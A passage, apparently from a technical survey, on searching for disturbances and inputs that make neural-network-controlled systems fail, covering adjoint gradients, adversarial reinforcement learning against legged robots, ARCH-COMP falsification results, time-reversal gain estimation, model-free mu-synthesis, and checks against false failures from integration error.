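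Random sampling fares even worse. Take the two-state example, start it at the origin and add a push w(t) along the first axis. The second coordinate stays at zero, and the first follows

dx₁/dt = −(1 − 4x₁²) x₁ + w.

The push can take any value between −0.3 and 0.3, and it changes every 0.02 seconds. The safety requirement is that x₁ stays at or below 0.5 for five seconds. A constant push of 0.3 breaks it after 3.2 seconds, and a constant push of 0.25 only just breaks it, after 4.97 seconds. But if the tester draws each of the 250 values at random, the pushes mostly cancel, and the state varies around the origin with a standard deviation of 0.017. The limit is almost thirty standard deviations away, so no realistic number of random runs would find the violation.

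### Describing the signal with fewer numbers

If the tester holds the push constant for the whole run, the search has one coordinate, and about one random run in twelve breaks the requirement. Control points use the same idea of reducing the number of coordinates to search. The number of control points matters, and so does how the program fills in the signal between them.

In the annual ARCH-COMP competition, research groups run their falsification tools on shared benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Part-X, which divides the input space into regions and fits a statistical model in each. One benchmark requires a car with an automatic transmission to stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When the input signals were smooth curves between control points, Part-X found no violation in ten trials. When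 the signals jumped from one constant value to the next, it found a violation in every trial, after 13 runs on average. For the same requirement on second gear, Part-X needed fewer runs with smooth curves (6) than with signals that jumped (67).

A tester who finds no violation with one signal shape should try another before adding control points. The first few runs should hold each input at its minimum or maximum, since this takes almost no effort and many violations occur only when an input stays at an extreme.

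### One run and one backward pass

Yaghoubi and Fainekos avoid control points altogether and compute the slope for every moment of the disturbance from a single run. Write the closed loop as dx/dt = f(x, w), where x contains the plant's state and any memory of the network. The search lowers the critical-point surrogate, extended to include the network's memory:

J = ½ |x(t*) − r|².

Here t* is the critical time. The entries of the vector r for the plant's coordinates are the critical point z*, and the entries for the network's memory are the memory's values at t*, so the memory adds nothing to J.

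Now change the start by a small δx(0) and the disturbance by a small δw(t). The state changes by δx(t), which to first order follows

d(δx)/dt = A(t) δx + B(t) δw,

where A and B contain the derivatives of f with respect to x and w along the run. The change in J is (x(t*) − r)'δx(t*). Solving this equation separately for each coordinate of the disturbance would again take thousands of calculations. The way around this is a second vector p(t), called the co-state, which starts at the critical time and runs backwards:

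p(t*) = x(t*) − r, dp/dt = −A(t)'p.

The product p'δx then changes at the rate

−p'A δx + p'(A δx + B δw) = p'B δw,

because the terms with A cancel. Integrating from 0 to t* gives

δJ = p(0)'δx(0) + ∫ p(t)'B(t) δw(t) dt.

The gradient with respect to the initial state is therefore p(0), and the gradient with respect to the disturbance at time t is B(t)'p(t). One forward run and one backward integration give both, however finely the disturbance varies over time. This is back-propagation in continuous time, which Yaghoubi and Fainekos derive with Lagrange multipliers.

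In the example with the push, A = −1 + 12x₁² and B = 1. A first run with a constant push of 0.1 ends at its highest point, x₁ = 0.103, so p(5) = 0.103 − 0.5 = −0.397. One second earlier p is −0.17, and at the start it is −0.004. Because p is negative throughout, a stronger push at any time lowers J, but strengthening it at the end has almost a hundred times the effect of strengthening it at the beginning.

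An ordinary gradient step would mainly strengthen the push in the last second or two and would have to be repeated. The closed-form step for a box constraint produces a constant push of 0.3 in one step, and the second run breaks the requirement. Forward differences would have needed 251 runs to find the same direction.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos take ordinary steps and clip the result to the allowed range. If the new run has a lower robustness value, they keep it and lengthen the next step. Otherwise they shorten the step and try the same direction again, which takes another run but no new derivatives.

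### Where the linearisations come from

To obtain A and B, Yaghoubi and Fainekos linearise the loop at sample times along the run and interpolate between them. Simulink can compute the linearisations block by block from the diagram, or numerically, by perturbing each state and input and measuring how the rates of change respond. Yaghoubi and Fainekos recommend the block-by-block option because it is faster and more accurate, but note that the numerical option extends the method to black-box systems.

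With the numerical option, this is still a zeroth-order method, but it applies finite differences to single time steps instead of whole runs, and the backward pass combines the results. This can greatly reduce the amount of simulation. The camera pendulum's next state depends on four inputs: its current angle, its velocity, the previous angle (through the stored picture) and the disturbance. Linearising one time step therefore takes four extra simulations of that step. Linearising all 500 steps takes about as much simulation as four extra runs, whereas forward differences over whole runs need 500 extra runs.

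The saving depends on being able to set the simulator to any state, including the network's memory, and run it for a single step. Compiled software that accepts only a starting state and an input signal does not allow this, and neither does a physical plant, where the tester would have to estimate the gains from experiments. The perturbations must also be large enough to change some pixels. Errors in the individual linearisations multiply along the run, so an unstable loop needs more accurate linearisations. A sensible check is to take a short step along the computed gradient and compare the change in J with the prediction.

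### The steam condenser

Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested the method on a simulated steam condenser with five state variables. A recurrent network with six memory states controls the condenser. The disturbance is the steam flow, which may vary between 3.99 and 4.01. The requirement is that the pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds.

They compared uniform random sampling with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse input to avoid getting stuck. They ran each method with and without local descent, which started whenever random sampling had failed to improve 50 times in a row, or simulated annealing 30 times.

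| Search | Trials with a violation | Runs, on average | Lowest robustness value, on average | Time, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0843 | over 60 s |
| simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0503 | over 60 s |
| random sampling and descent | 50 of 50 | 87 | −0.0018 | 15.8 s |
| simulated annealing and descent | 50 of 50 | 62 | −0.0016 | 13.1 s |

The times include the linearisations, which the run counts leave out. Each run took about 0.1 seconds without descent and about 0.2 seconds with it. The combined searches still finished in about 15 seconds, while the other two ran for a minute without success.

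Descent alone found no violation from constant flows of 3.99, 4.00 and 4.01. Each time, it lowered the robustness value from around 0.2 to between 0.0002 and 0.0003 and stopped there. The random search has to find a starting point from which descent can bring the robustness value below zero.

This is strong evidence for one plant with one input. Part of the advantage may come from descent being able to shape the flow freely, while random samplers usually vary a limited number of control points. The violations are also small, less than 0.002 beyond a band 0.5 wide. In a second example, a small nonlinear system with a five-layer network, descent from a zero disturbance found a violation by itself, but with a robustness value of only −0.00000077. Integrator error could explain a value that small, so the result would need to be checked with a more accurate rerun.

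### Exact gradients for the network, outcomes for the plant

A tester often has the controller's weights even if the plant is a black box. The tester can then compute the network's derivatives exactly and quickly, and needs simulation runs only for the plant's response. *Zero-One Attack* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) uses this separation to search for small errors in the network's observations. An inner loop takes projected gradient steps through the network, while an outer loop uses only the outcomes of runs. This reduces the number of coordinates in the outer search.

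Half Cheetah, the simulated running robot on which they tested the attack, shows why. Its network receives 17 numbers and outputs six torques. If, for example, the outer loop chooses target torques and the inner loop looks for the observation error that brings the network's output closest to them, the outer search has six coordinates per time step instead of 17.

Against the strongest defence at the time, the attack lowered the robot's performance by 195% more than the best earlier attack. If the earlier attack had reduced the reward by 100 points, this one would have reduced it by 295. Bak and colleagues also let the attacker shift when the controller runs. Real-time schedulers usually guarantee that a controller runs once per period, but not that the intervals between runs are equal. Adding this timing jitter to the attack raised the figure from 195% to 522%.

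The jitter result is useful for designing tests, because a simulator that runs the controller at perfectly regular intervals cannot reveal this weakness. Adding jitter takes only one coordinate per control step. However, the percentages measure lost reward, and a robot that runs slowly or inefficiently loses reward without breaking any safety requirement.

### Training a network to cause the failure

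In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a second network, the adversary, that observes a four-legged robot and chooses the next disturbance at every step. The search variables are the adversary's weights, whose number does not depend on the length of the run. Because the adversary reacts to the robot, the same weights can work from many starting states, while a fixed disturbance signal may fail if the starting state changes.

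PPO trains the adversary with a gradient estimated from simulated outcomes. The adversary varies its disturbances at random, and PPO raises the probability of the variations that led to better results than expected. This requires derivatives of the adversary but not of the robot or its controller.

When Shi and colleagues gave the adversary the negative of the controller's reward, it made the robot follow speed commands badly and use large torques, but did not make it fall. A fall ends the run with a reward of zero, which can be better for the controller than the accumulated penalties for walking badly, so the adversary could score higher by keeping the robot upright. In the version that worked, the adversary loses a point for every step the robot survives and gains smaller amounts for tilting the body, shaking it, and driving the joint torques over their limits. Training failed when the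 survival penalty was removed, but removing the smaller terms only made it take two to three times as many iterations.

Shi and colleagues first tested a simple controller walking at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground in simulation. They compared a trained adversary, which could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each axis, with four standard tests: a constant random push, random pushes that change every two seconds, pushes of maximum force in random directions, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of the standard tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary caused one every time. The comparison leaves out the runs that trained the adversary, so it does not show how many runs each method needs in total. It does show that a controller can stay upright through 1,000 trials of random pushes and still fall under well-timed pushes of the same size.

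Human testers did not do much better than the random pushes. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes with a joystick to make the robot fall, and three succeeded. Those three took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary with similarly limited observations and reaction speed.

The main target was a walking controller used in the caves and tunnels of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. The adversary could change the speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second, add up to 3° of error to the measured orientation, and push the feet with up to 15 newtons. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so going from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds.

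Sensor errors, commands and pushes did not cause a fall when applied alone, but every pair of them did. This controller would therefore have passed a test programme that checked each kind of disturbance separately. Searching over all three together is a larger problem, but failures may occur only when they are combined.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the attack on the real robot, with commands and orientation errors but no pushes. They stopped each test just before the fall to protect the hardware. The attack destabilised the robot both in simulation and in reality when orientation errors were limited to 3°, but in neither when they were limited to 2°. On a flat indoor floor, the robot's estimate of its orientation was sometimes off by almost 3°, so errors of about this size occur in ordinary operation, although they would rarely follow the adversary's pattern.

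Left unrestricted, the adversary jumped between the largest positive and negative errors, much like the closed-form step on a box. Any disturbance search needs to address this pattern. Shi and colleagues penalised the product of the sizes of the adversary's layers, which limits how abruptly its output can change with the robot's state. A tester using gradients of a run can get a similar effect by limiting how much the disturbance changes per step, or by searching over a few smoothly interpolated control points.

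An adversary usually finds only one way to make the controller fail. In the simple test, Shi and colleagues first allowed sideways pushes from only one direction, retrained the controller against them, and then allowed pushes from both directions. The new adversary made the controller fail again, mostly with pushes from the other side. Changing the reward also led to different failures, such as the body hitting a leg or a knee motor exceeding its torque limit.

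### Searches that estimate no gradient of the run

**Bayesian optimisation** fits a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, to all the runs so far. The model predicts the robustness value for every untested input and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The next run tests an input with a low predicted value or large uncertainty, depending on the chosen rule. This method makes much better use of earlier runs than finite differences do, so it is attractive when only a few dozen runs are possible. Kötz and colleagues note that it scales poorly with the number of coordinates, so it needs a disturbance with few control points.

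In *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022) compared Bayesian optimisation with random search on a learned cart-pole controller with seven uncertain parameters. A single forward-difference gradient would have taken eight of their 25 to 30 runs. The lowest robustness value found averaged −0.0994 with Bayesian optimisation and −0.0980 with random search. Adding a faster but less accurate simulator to Bayesian optimisation improved the average to −0.1023 and reduced the number of runs on the accurate simulator by up to 20%.

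These differences are small, probably because the test was too easy. The cart's position had to stay within 1 of the centre, but the search could perturb it by up to 2. If that perturbation applies at the start, about half of all random inputs break the requirement before the controller acts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about rare failures.

**Evolutionary search** tests a group of inputs, keeps the better ones and creates new inputs near them. CMA-ES, a widely used version, draws inputs from a Gaussian distribution and adapts the distribution's centre and shape. It uses only the ranking of the outcomes, so a jump of 1,000 has the same effect as a jump of 1 that produces the same ranking. It also doesn't need perturbations small enough to estimate a derivative. But it needs whole groups of runs to get the information that one accurate gradient would provide, and adapting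 the shape becomes slow when the input has hundreds of coordinates.

**Adaptive stress testing** looks for a likely failure instead of the most severe one. It treats the disturbance as a sequence of decisions and rewards the search for causing a failure and for using probable disturbances. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) list tree search and deep reinforcement learning among the methods for this search in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. In their tests, an adversary steers several ships towards one with a collision-avoidance system. The adversary cannot observe the complete state of the simulation, so they give it a memory of past observations. After training, the adversary also worked in other traffic situations and against another version of the collision-avoidance system.

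The answer depends heavily on the probability model. If each value of the push in the two-state example is independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty for a push w is w²/0.02 per time step. The total penalty is then about 714 for a push of 0.3 held for 3.2 seconds and about 777 for a push of 0.25 held for 4.97 seconds. The stronger, shorter push is more likely, but both are practically impossible under this model. Real wind often blows steadily from one direction, so a realistic model has to make successive values similar.

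A gradient search can also use such a probability term, because its derivative is known exactly. The tester can add the term to J to find a smaller or more plausible disturbance that violates the requirement.

**Learned models of the plant** are another source of gradients. Kötz and colleagues start from a run with a random input, fit a differential equation to the recorded motion, and use the equation's derivatives to compute a disturbance that should break the requirement. They then test this disturbance on the real system or original simulator. If it doesn't cause a violation, they use the new run to improve the model and repeat the process. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer runs than methods that do not model the dynamics. This is plausible for a plant with a few smooth states, because every run contains hundreds of measurements of the motion, and a search that keeps only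 one robustness value discards them.

### What wins in the 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the falsification category of ARCH-COMP 2026. Each had ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 runs per trial. The table gives the number of successful trials and, in brackets, the average number of runs in those trials, all for disturbances with prescribed control points:

| Requirement | Random sampling | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
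|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| car: stay in fourth gear for 2.5 s | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
| car: speed below 50 for 8 s at low engine speed | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| five cars: timed distance rule | 10 (37) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |
| magnet with neural controller: settle after a change | 10 (277) | no entry | 10 (127) | 10 (158) | 10 (76) |
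| the same with a wider tolerance | 4 (358) | no entry | 5 (809) | 10 (170) | 0 |
| pacemaker: 8 to 15 beats in 10 s | 6 (576) | no entry | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (201) |

CRLFal trains an adversary with reinforcement learning and rewards it during the run for behaviour that contributes to a violation. ForeSee combines a tree search over the parts of the formula with CMA-ES. GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs, and ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimisation.

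The adversary is the most consistent on the car problems. It does well where the timing of several inputs matters, probably because it receives information at every step instead of one number per run. It was limited to only 100 runs.

The language model does best when the signal names suggest which inputs will break the requirement. GLLMPro broke a speed limit on its first run in all ten trials by pressing the throttle and leaving the brake alone. It did worse than random sampling on the gear-shift requirement and the timed distance rule, where common sense about cars helps little. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' own language-model tool needed the fewest runs on 14 of 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, and on six of them it typically needed only one. They attribute this to including the signal names, the recorded outputs and the critical time in the prompt. These benchmarks have been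 public for years, so the model's training data may also have included some of them.

Bayesian optimisation was faster than the other tools in the table on the magnet's easier requirement, but ATheNA, a tool that adds a hand-written guide for each problem, needed only 53 runs. The figures for ConBO-LS date from 2025 and are not quite comparable, because its 1,500 runs were shared across all of a model's requirements. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a best tool.

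They also check the submitted inputs independently, which proved necessary. For two fuel-control requirements, Part-X reported violations in all ten trials, but the check confirmed none of them. Two other tools produced valid throttle values for the same model, but these were so close to the limit of 61.2 that they were rounded up to it when exported, and the check rejected them.

None of the eight tools estimates the gradient of a run by finite differences or computes a co-state, so the competition does not show how those methods compare. The benchmarks do include the steam condenser of Yaghoubi and Fainekos, but nobody recorded a violation on it, even in the division where entrants choose their own signal shapes. With the steam flow divided into 20 constant segments, Part-X estimates with 95% confidence that the share of inputs that break the requirement is at most 0.000027. Even at that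 upper limit, 1,500 random runs would have only a 4% chance of finding a violation. Local descent found one in all 50 of its original trials, so entering it on this benchmark would directly test whether gradients still find failures that the newer tools miss.

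## Estimating gradients from experiments on a physical plant

When each run is an experiment on a real machine, the tester can't place the plant exactly at x or x + h. In the two-state example at (0.4, 0.2), with T = 2 and h = 0.01, if the starts miss their targets with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each coordinate, the forward differences have a typical error of 0.11, while the true entries are only 0.148 and 0.035. The tester can reduce this error by measuring where each run started and using the measured displacements as the directions in linear interpolation, so that only the sensor's error matters. With a sensor error of 0.0005, the typical error falls to about 0.01, as long as the displacements are not nearly parallel.

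The noise differs from one experiment to the next, so the tester can't use common random numbers, and repeating the experiments improves the estimate only slowly. A motor that warms up or wears also makes the measurements drift. Running each pair twice, in the order +h, −h, −h, +h, cancels any steady drift.

Time also limits the number of runs. If each experiment took one minute, including the reset, the bisection that took 789 simulated runs would take 13 hours on the plant. A search that finds a crash may also wreck the machine. To avoid this, the tester can stop each run just before the failure, as in the tests of the four-legged robot, or apply only small signals and measure how close the loop is to instability.

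### Gain and the small-gain condition

Let u be an input signal, y the output it produces, and |u| the square root of the sum of its squared samples. The gain γ of a system is the largest possible value of |y|/|u| over all nonzero inputs.

To measure a stability margin, the tester leaves the controller running, adds a small test signal w to its command, and records the command v with which the controller responds. Here γ is the gain from w to v. Now suppose the real actuator differs from the one assumed in the design, and adds an error Δ(v) to every command. This closes a second loop around the first, in which w = e + Δ(v), where e is any outside disturbance. If the error has gain β, then

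|w| ≤ |e| + β|v| ≤ |e| + βγ|w|, so |w| ≤ |e| / (1 − βγ) whenever βγ < 1.

A finite disturbance therefore causes only a finite response. This is the small-gain condition, under which a loop of two stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below one. With γ = 4, the loop stays stable under every actuator error with a gain below 0.25. For a linear loop, this limit is exact because some error with a gain of 0.25 makes the loop unstable.

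Apart from noise, the ratio |v|/|w| measured with any one signal is at most γ, so its inverse is an upper limit on the margin 1/γ. If a manufacturer claims that a linear loop tolerates all actuator errors up to 40%, one test signal with a ratio above 2.5 refutes the claim without a crash. A lower ratio doesn't confirm the claim, since another signal might give a higher one. The tester therefore needs to search for the signal with the highest ratio, and for signals with 1,000 samples, that search has 1,000 dimensions.

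### Two experiments per gradient

Forward differences would take 1,001 experiments to estimate one gradient. In *Sampling Strategies for Data-Driven Inference of Input-Output System Properties*, Koch, Montenbruck and Allgöwer (2019) show that two experiments are enough if the system is linear, doesn't change over time, and starts each experiment at rest. They build on *Non-parametric methods for L2-gain estimation using iterative experiments* by Wahlberg, Barenthin Syberg and Hjalmarsson (2010), who wanted to measure a model's error when that error is too complex for a simple model to describe.

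Write the experiment as y = Gu. If a single pulse of size one produces the outputs g₀, g₁, g₂, …, then row i and column j of the matrix G contain gᵢ₋ⱼ, or zero where j is larger than i. The tester maximises ρ(u) = |Gu|²/|u|², whose gradient for a signal of length one is

∇ρ(u) = 2G'Gu − 2ρ(u)u.

The first experiment gives Gu. The difficulty is to multiply the result by G', the transpose of an unknown matrix. Let P be the operation that reverses a signal in time. Reversing both the rows and the columns of G puts gⱼ₋ᵢ where gᵢ₋ⱼ was, which is exactly the transpose, so G' = PGP and

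G'Gu = PGP(Gu).

The tester therefore records the output, plays it backwards into the plant as the next input, and reverses the new output in time. This takes two experiments, however long the signal is. The second experiment replaces the backward pass in back-propagation and requires no equations.

A plant with y(t) = 0.5 y(t−1) + u(t) and three samples shows the steps. The input (1, 0, 0) gives the output (1, 0.5, 0.25), so ρ is 1.3125 and the ratio |y|/|u| is its square root, 1.146. Played backwards, this output becomes the input (0.25, 0.5, 1), and the plant responds with (0.25, 0.625, 1.3125). Reversing that gives G'Gu = (1.3125, 0.625, 0.25), so the gradient is (0, 1.25, 0.5). The tester can take a small step along it, or scale G'Gu to length one and use it as the next input. The second option is the power method, which is also the closed-form step on a ball:

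| Experiments so far | Input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.146 |
| 3 | (0.890, 0.424, 0.169) | 1.382 |
| 5 | (0.746, 0.592, 0.305) | 1.452 |
| 7 | (0.672, 0.641, 0.371) | 1.464 |
| limit | (0.619, 0.663, 0.422) | 1.467 |

The plant's true gain is 2, but no three-sample signal can reach that ratio. With 20 samples the highest possible ratio is 1.96, and with 100 it is 1.998. Longer signals make each experiment take longer but don't increase the number of experiments needed for each gradient.

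Koch and colleagues also describe a version with one experiment per step, in which the tester reverses each output, rescales it and uses it as the next input. This doesn't save experiments, because two of these steps equal one step of the power method above. But the tester gets a new ratio after every experiment and can rescale each signal to a safe size.

Noise that is independent, averages to zero and affects only the recorded output biases the ratio but not the gradient. Suppose the same plant receives its worst input of 1,000 samples, scaled to length one, and each recorded output sample has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise adds 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 to |y|², which should be 4, so the ratio comes out near 2.5 instead of 2. A tester could then wrongly reject a good loop. Koch and colleagues recommend computing ρ as the product u·(G'Gu) from the second experiment instead.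 The noise in this product averages to zero, and here it typically changes the estimated gain by only about 0.03.

Koch and colleagues simulated a plant with 84 state variables and a gain of 10.8, with errors of up to 50% in each of the 10,000 output samples. Their gradient search still came close to the true gain after a few steps. They also fitted standard models to the data from the first experiment. Of the eleven fits that worked, seven gave a gain within 3% of the true value, and the other four gave gains from 1.49 to 48.6. Model fitting needs fewer experiments, but someone who doesn't know the true gain can't tell which fits are accurate.

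The number of experiments rises quickly as the plant gains inputs and outputs. A transpose also swaps inputs and outputs, which reversing time does not do, so the tester has to feed in each channel separately. With m inputs and m outputs, a gradient takes m² + 1 experiments, or 37 for a robot with six motors and six sensors. The tester needs fewer if some channels are known not to affect each other. In *Iterative data-driven H-infinity norm estimation of multivariable systems*, Oomen, van der Maas and colleagues apply a multivariable method to active vibration isolation and use the estimated gain of the model error to design the controller.

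### Errors in several places: model-free μ-synthesis

The gain can make a loop look more fragile than it is. Suppose two actuators have separate errors, and the loop responds to their test signals with

v₁ = 10w₂ and v₂ = 0.1w₁.

If each error stays in its own channel, a signal that goes once around both channels is multiplied by 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the true margin is 100%. The structured singular value μ accounts for only this kind of error. Here μ is 1, and the margin is 1/μ. The gain is 10, which gives a margin of only 10% because it also accounts for errors that carry one actuator's command over to the other.

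Changing the units of one channel shows this. If the tester measures v₁ and w₁ in units ten times as large, both factors become 1, and so does the gain. Such a rescaling does not affect errors that stay in their own channels, so the smallest gain over all scalings D is an upper bound on μ. Designing a controller K to make this bound small is called μ-synthesis. The usual method, DK-iteration, alternates between improving K with D fixed and improving D with K fixed.

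*Model-Free µ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) does this using only simulated runs. The method estimates each gain by time reversal and the gradient over the scalings by central differences, changing the logarithm of one scaling at a time. The problem is convex in these logarithms, so this part of the search has no poor local minimum. In a test with two masses joined by a spring and 25% errors in both actuators, the result was within 2% of DK-iteration with a known model. The runs had windows of 100 steps, and the search took about 2,500 controller updates, or 25 minutes on a laptop.

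On a real machine, the same 2,500 updates would take 14 hours at 20 seconds each. With two inputs and two outputs, one step of the power method takes five experiments. If a gain estimate takes ten steps, it needs 50 experiments. A central-difference gradient over the two scalings alone needs four such estimates, or 200 experiments.

In *Model-Free µ-Synthesis* (2024), Keivan, Guo and colleagues stopped alternating between the controller K and the scaling D and searched over both together, because DK-iteration can get stuck. In a known example, the aim is to minimise the gain of the matrix with rows (−1, d) and (Q/d, 1), where Q is the controller and d the scaling. For a fixed Q the best d is √Q, and for a fixed d the best Q is d². DK-iteration started at Q = 72 therefore sets d to 8.485 and stays there, with a gain of 8.54, although the gain approaches 1 as Q and d shrink together. Sphere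 smoothing, with one random direction and two gain estimates per step, changed Q and d at the same time and found the optimum.

They also tested larger random systems against MATLAB's model-based function musyn. Their other method, non-derivative sampling, estimates gradients at several random points nearby and combines them into one direction. Lower values are better:

| States | Non-derivative sampling | Sphere smoothing | musyn |
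|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 18.7 |
| 30 | 38.4 | 37.1 | 32.5 |

The model-free searches did better on the two smaller systems and at least 14% worse on the largest. Both searches need a stabilising controller to start from. Toso, Ye and Anderson (2025) say in *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* that finding such a controller for an unknown plant can be as hard as learning the best one.

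A tester already has a controller, so only the search over D remains. The result of this search is hard to interpret because it can lie on either side of μ. The smallest gain over D is at least μ, but time reversal usually underestimates each gain. For this reason, Keivan and colleagues added small constants to their 2021 estimates. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025) instead introduces a power iteration that uses only data and gives a lower bound on μ for a linear system. A lower bound is more useful for testing because it can refute a claimed margin.

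### When the controller is nonlinear

Everything so far assumes a linear loop, but a neural network is nonlinear. For a nonlinear system y = F(u), the gradient of |y|² is 2J'y, where J is the matrix of derivatives along that run. The time-reversal method plays the output backwards through the system, which applies F again instead of J'. With one sample and y = u³, the true gradient at u = 0.5 is 0.19, while the time-reversal method gives 0.004.

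The two experiments contain a check for this, because |y|² equals u·(G'Gu) in a linear system without noise. In the three-sample example both quantities are 1.3125, but in the cubic one they are 0.0156 and 0.001. A clear mismatch means the system is nonlinear, the noise is large, or the plant was not at rest.

A nonlinear controller often behaves linearly when signals are small. A network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs and block negative ones, is exactly linear apart from a constant as long as the signal is too small to switch any unit on or off. But if the controller steers by camera, it does not respond to signals too small to change a pixel.

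A small signal also says little about large disturbances. In the two-state example, a constant push w along the first axis moves the state to a new resting point x₁, if one exists:

| Push w | Resting point x₁ | Ratio x₁/w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.105 | 1.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.170 | 1.13 |
| 0.19 | 0.262 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | none, the state diverges | |

A test at 0.01 does not show that a push of 0.20 makes the loop diverge. The tester should therefore raise the amplitude in small steps and stop once the ratio clearly rises, here at about 0.15. But if a contact or a protective switch causes the failure, the ratio may stay constant right up to it.

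In *Validation of Stability for an Induction Machine Drive Using Power Iterations*, Barenthin, Mosskull and colleagues (2005) used time reversal anyway on a nonlinear system, the electric drive of a rail vehicle. They tested the drive on an industrial hardware-in-the-loop simulator, which connects real control equipment to a simulated machine. They wanted to know whether the nonlinear part left out of their linear model could make the loop unstable. The small-gain condition rules this out if the gain around the loop, from the voltage through the nonlinear part and back, is below one.

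They tested 100 motor speeds with 19 iterations each, and limited the test signal to 200 volts on a 1,700-volt supply so that the drive would not trip. All the measured gains were well below one. At high speeds, the iterations found signals with a higher gain than the sine waves that engineers had chosen from their knowledge of the drive. Below 30 Hz, the estimate didn't change between iterations, most likely because measurement offsets and other disturbances were larger than the effect they wanted to measure.

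Barenthin and colleagues point out that there is no theory for how close such an estimate comes to the true gain of a nonlinear system. The voltage limit makes the estimate less certain still, because the gain may be higher for larger signals. Their result makes instability less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

If the check fails even for the smallest usable signals, the tester has to return to finite differences and describe the signal with a few control points. With three control points, central differences take six experiments, or twelve if they are run in the order that cancels drift. Unlike time reversal, finite differences also work for a nonlinear loop.

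## Confirming a failure and judging a search that found none

A run can break the requirement because of an error in the simulator rather than the controller. A search that finds no failing run may have been too weak. Either way, the tester should use some further runs to check the result.

### Repeating a failed run with a finer step

Integration error alone can make a stable loop diverge. Take a loop that swings at ω = 5 radians per second with a damping ratio of ζ = 0.04, so that each swing is 22% smaller than the last. The pendulum equations of Havens and colleagues use the explicit Euler method, which moves the state along its current velocity for one time step dt. In this loop, the method multiplies the squared amplitude at every step by

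1 − 2ζω dt + ω² dt².

The middle term comes from the damping, and the last is an error that adds energy. The error outweighs the damping when dt exceeds 2ζ/ω, which is 0.016 seconds here:

| Time step | Amplitude after 20 s, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 2.7 |
| 0.01 s | 0.22 |
| 0.005 s | 0.064 |
| 0.001 s | 0.024 |
| exact solution | 0.018 |

A tester who used only the 0.02-second step would report an unstable loop. Halving the step once reveals the error, and the tester should keep halving it until the outcome barely changes.

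Only the integrator's step should shrink, while the controller keeps running every 0.02 seconds. The camera network infers the rod's speed from two successive pictures. If the pictures also came twice as often, the network would infer half the rod's actual speed, and the test would be of a different loop.

A second integrator is a useful check because its errors are different. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which combines four velocities per step, gives 0.018 even with a step of 0.02 seconds. The implicit Euler method removes energy, whereas the explicit one adds it. If the damping ratio is −0.04, the real oscillation grows 55-fold in 20 seconds, but implicit Euler with the same step shrinks it to 0.37 of its initial size and would hide the failure.

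*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* reports that making the simulation time step four times finer changed the verdict for 0.24% of starting states in two problems with a wheeled robot, and for 0.74% with a quadrotor. When two simulations disagreed about 41 of 9,000 states, a finer rerun showed that three of the 41 were false failures. The tested states covered the whole test range, whereas a gradient search moves toward the boundary of the region of attraction, where small errors most easily change the verdict. A larger share of the failures it finds is therefore probably false.

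### Letting the run continue

A tight tolerance or a short horizon can also produce a false failure. In the two-state example, the starts (0.499, 0) and (0.501, 0) lie on either side of the boundary:

| Start | Squared norm at 2 s | At 4 s | At 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.499, 0) | 0.205 | 0.019 | 0.000007 |
| (0.501, 0) | 0.320 | diverged at 2.76 s | diverged |

With δ = 0.01, both starts fail at two seconds, and the one that eventually converges still fails at four seconds. The tester should keep doubling the horizon until the state either comes close enough to the equilibrium to be safe or passes a limit beyond which it can't recover.

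If neither happens, the loop may have settled into a steady oscillation. Its peaks stay the same size from one stretch of the run to the next, whereas in a slowly converging run they shrink. Starting a run at the equilibrium itself also helps show whether the loop stays there. If a camera-controlled rod comes to rest 0.04 radians off vertical, the squared norm of its state never falls below 0.0016, so every start fails with δ = 0.001.

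A longer run matters only for claims about eventual convergence. If the requirement is that the speed never exceeds 120, later behavior can't undo a violation. For such a requirement, the tester should instead check that the violation is much larger than the change in the robustness value from halving the step.

Runs that passed are also worth repeating with a longer horizon, at least those with the highest objective values. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) shows a run that closely follows the optimal, stable trajectory until about t = 15 and then becomes unstable. That run would have passed a test with a horizon of 10.

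### Nearby starts and physical plausibility

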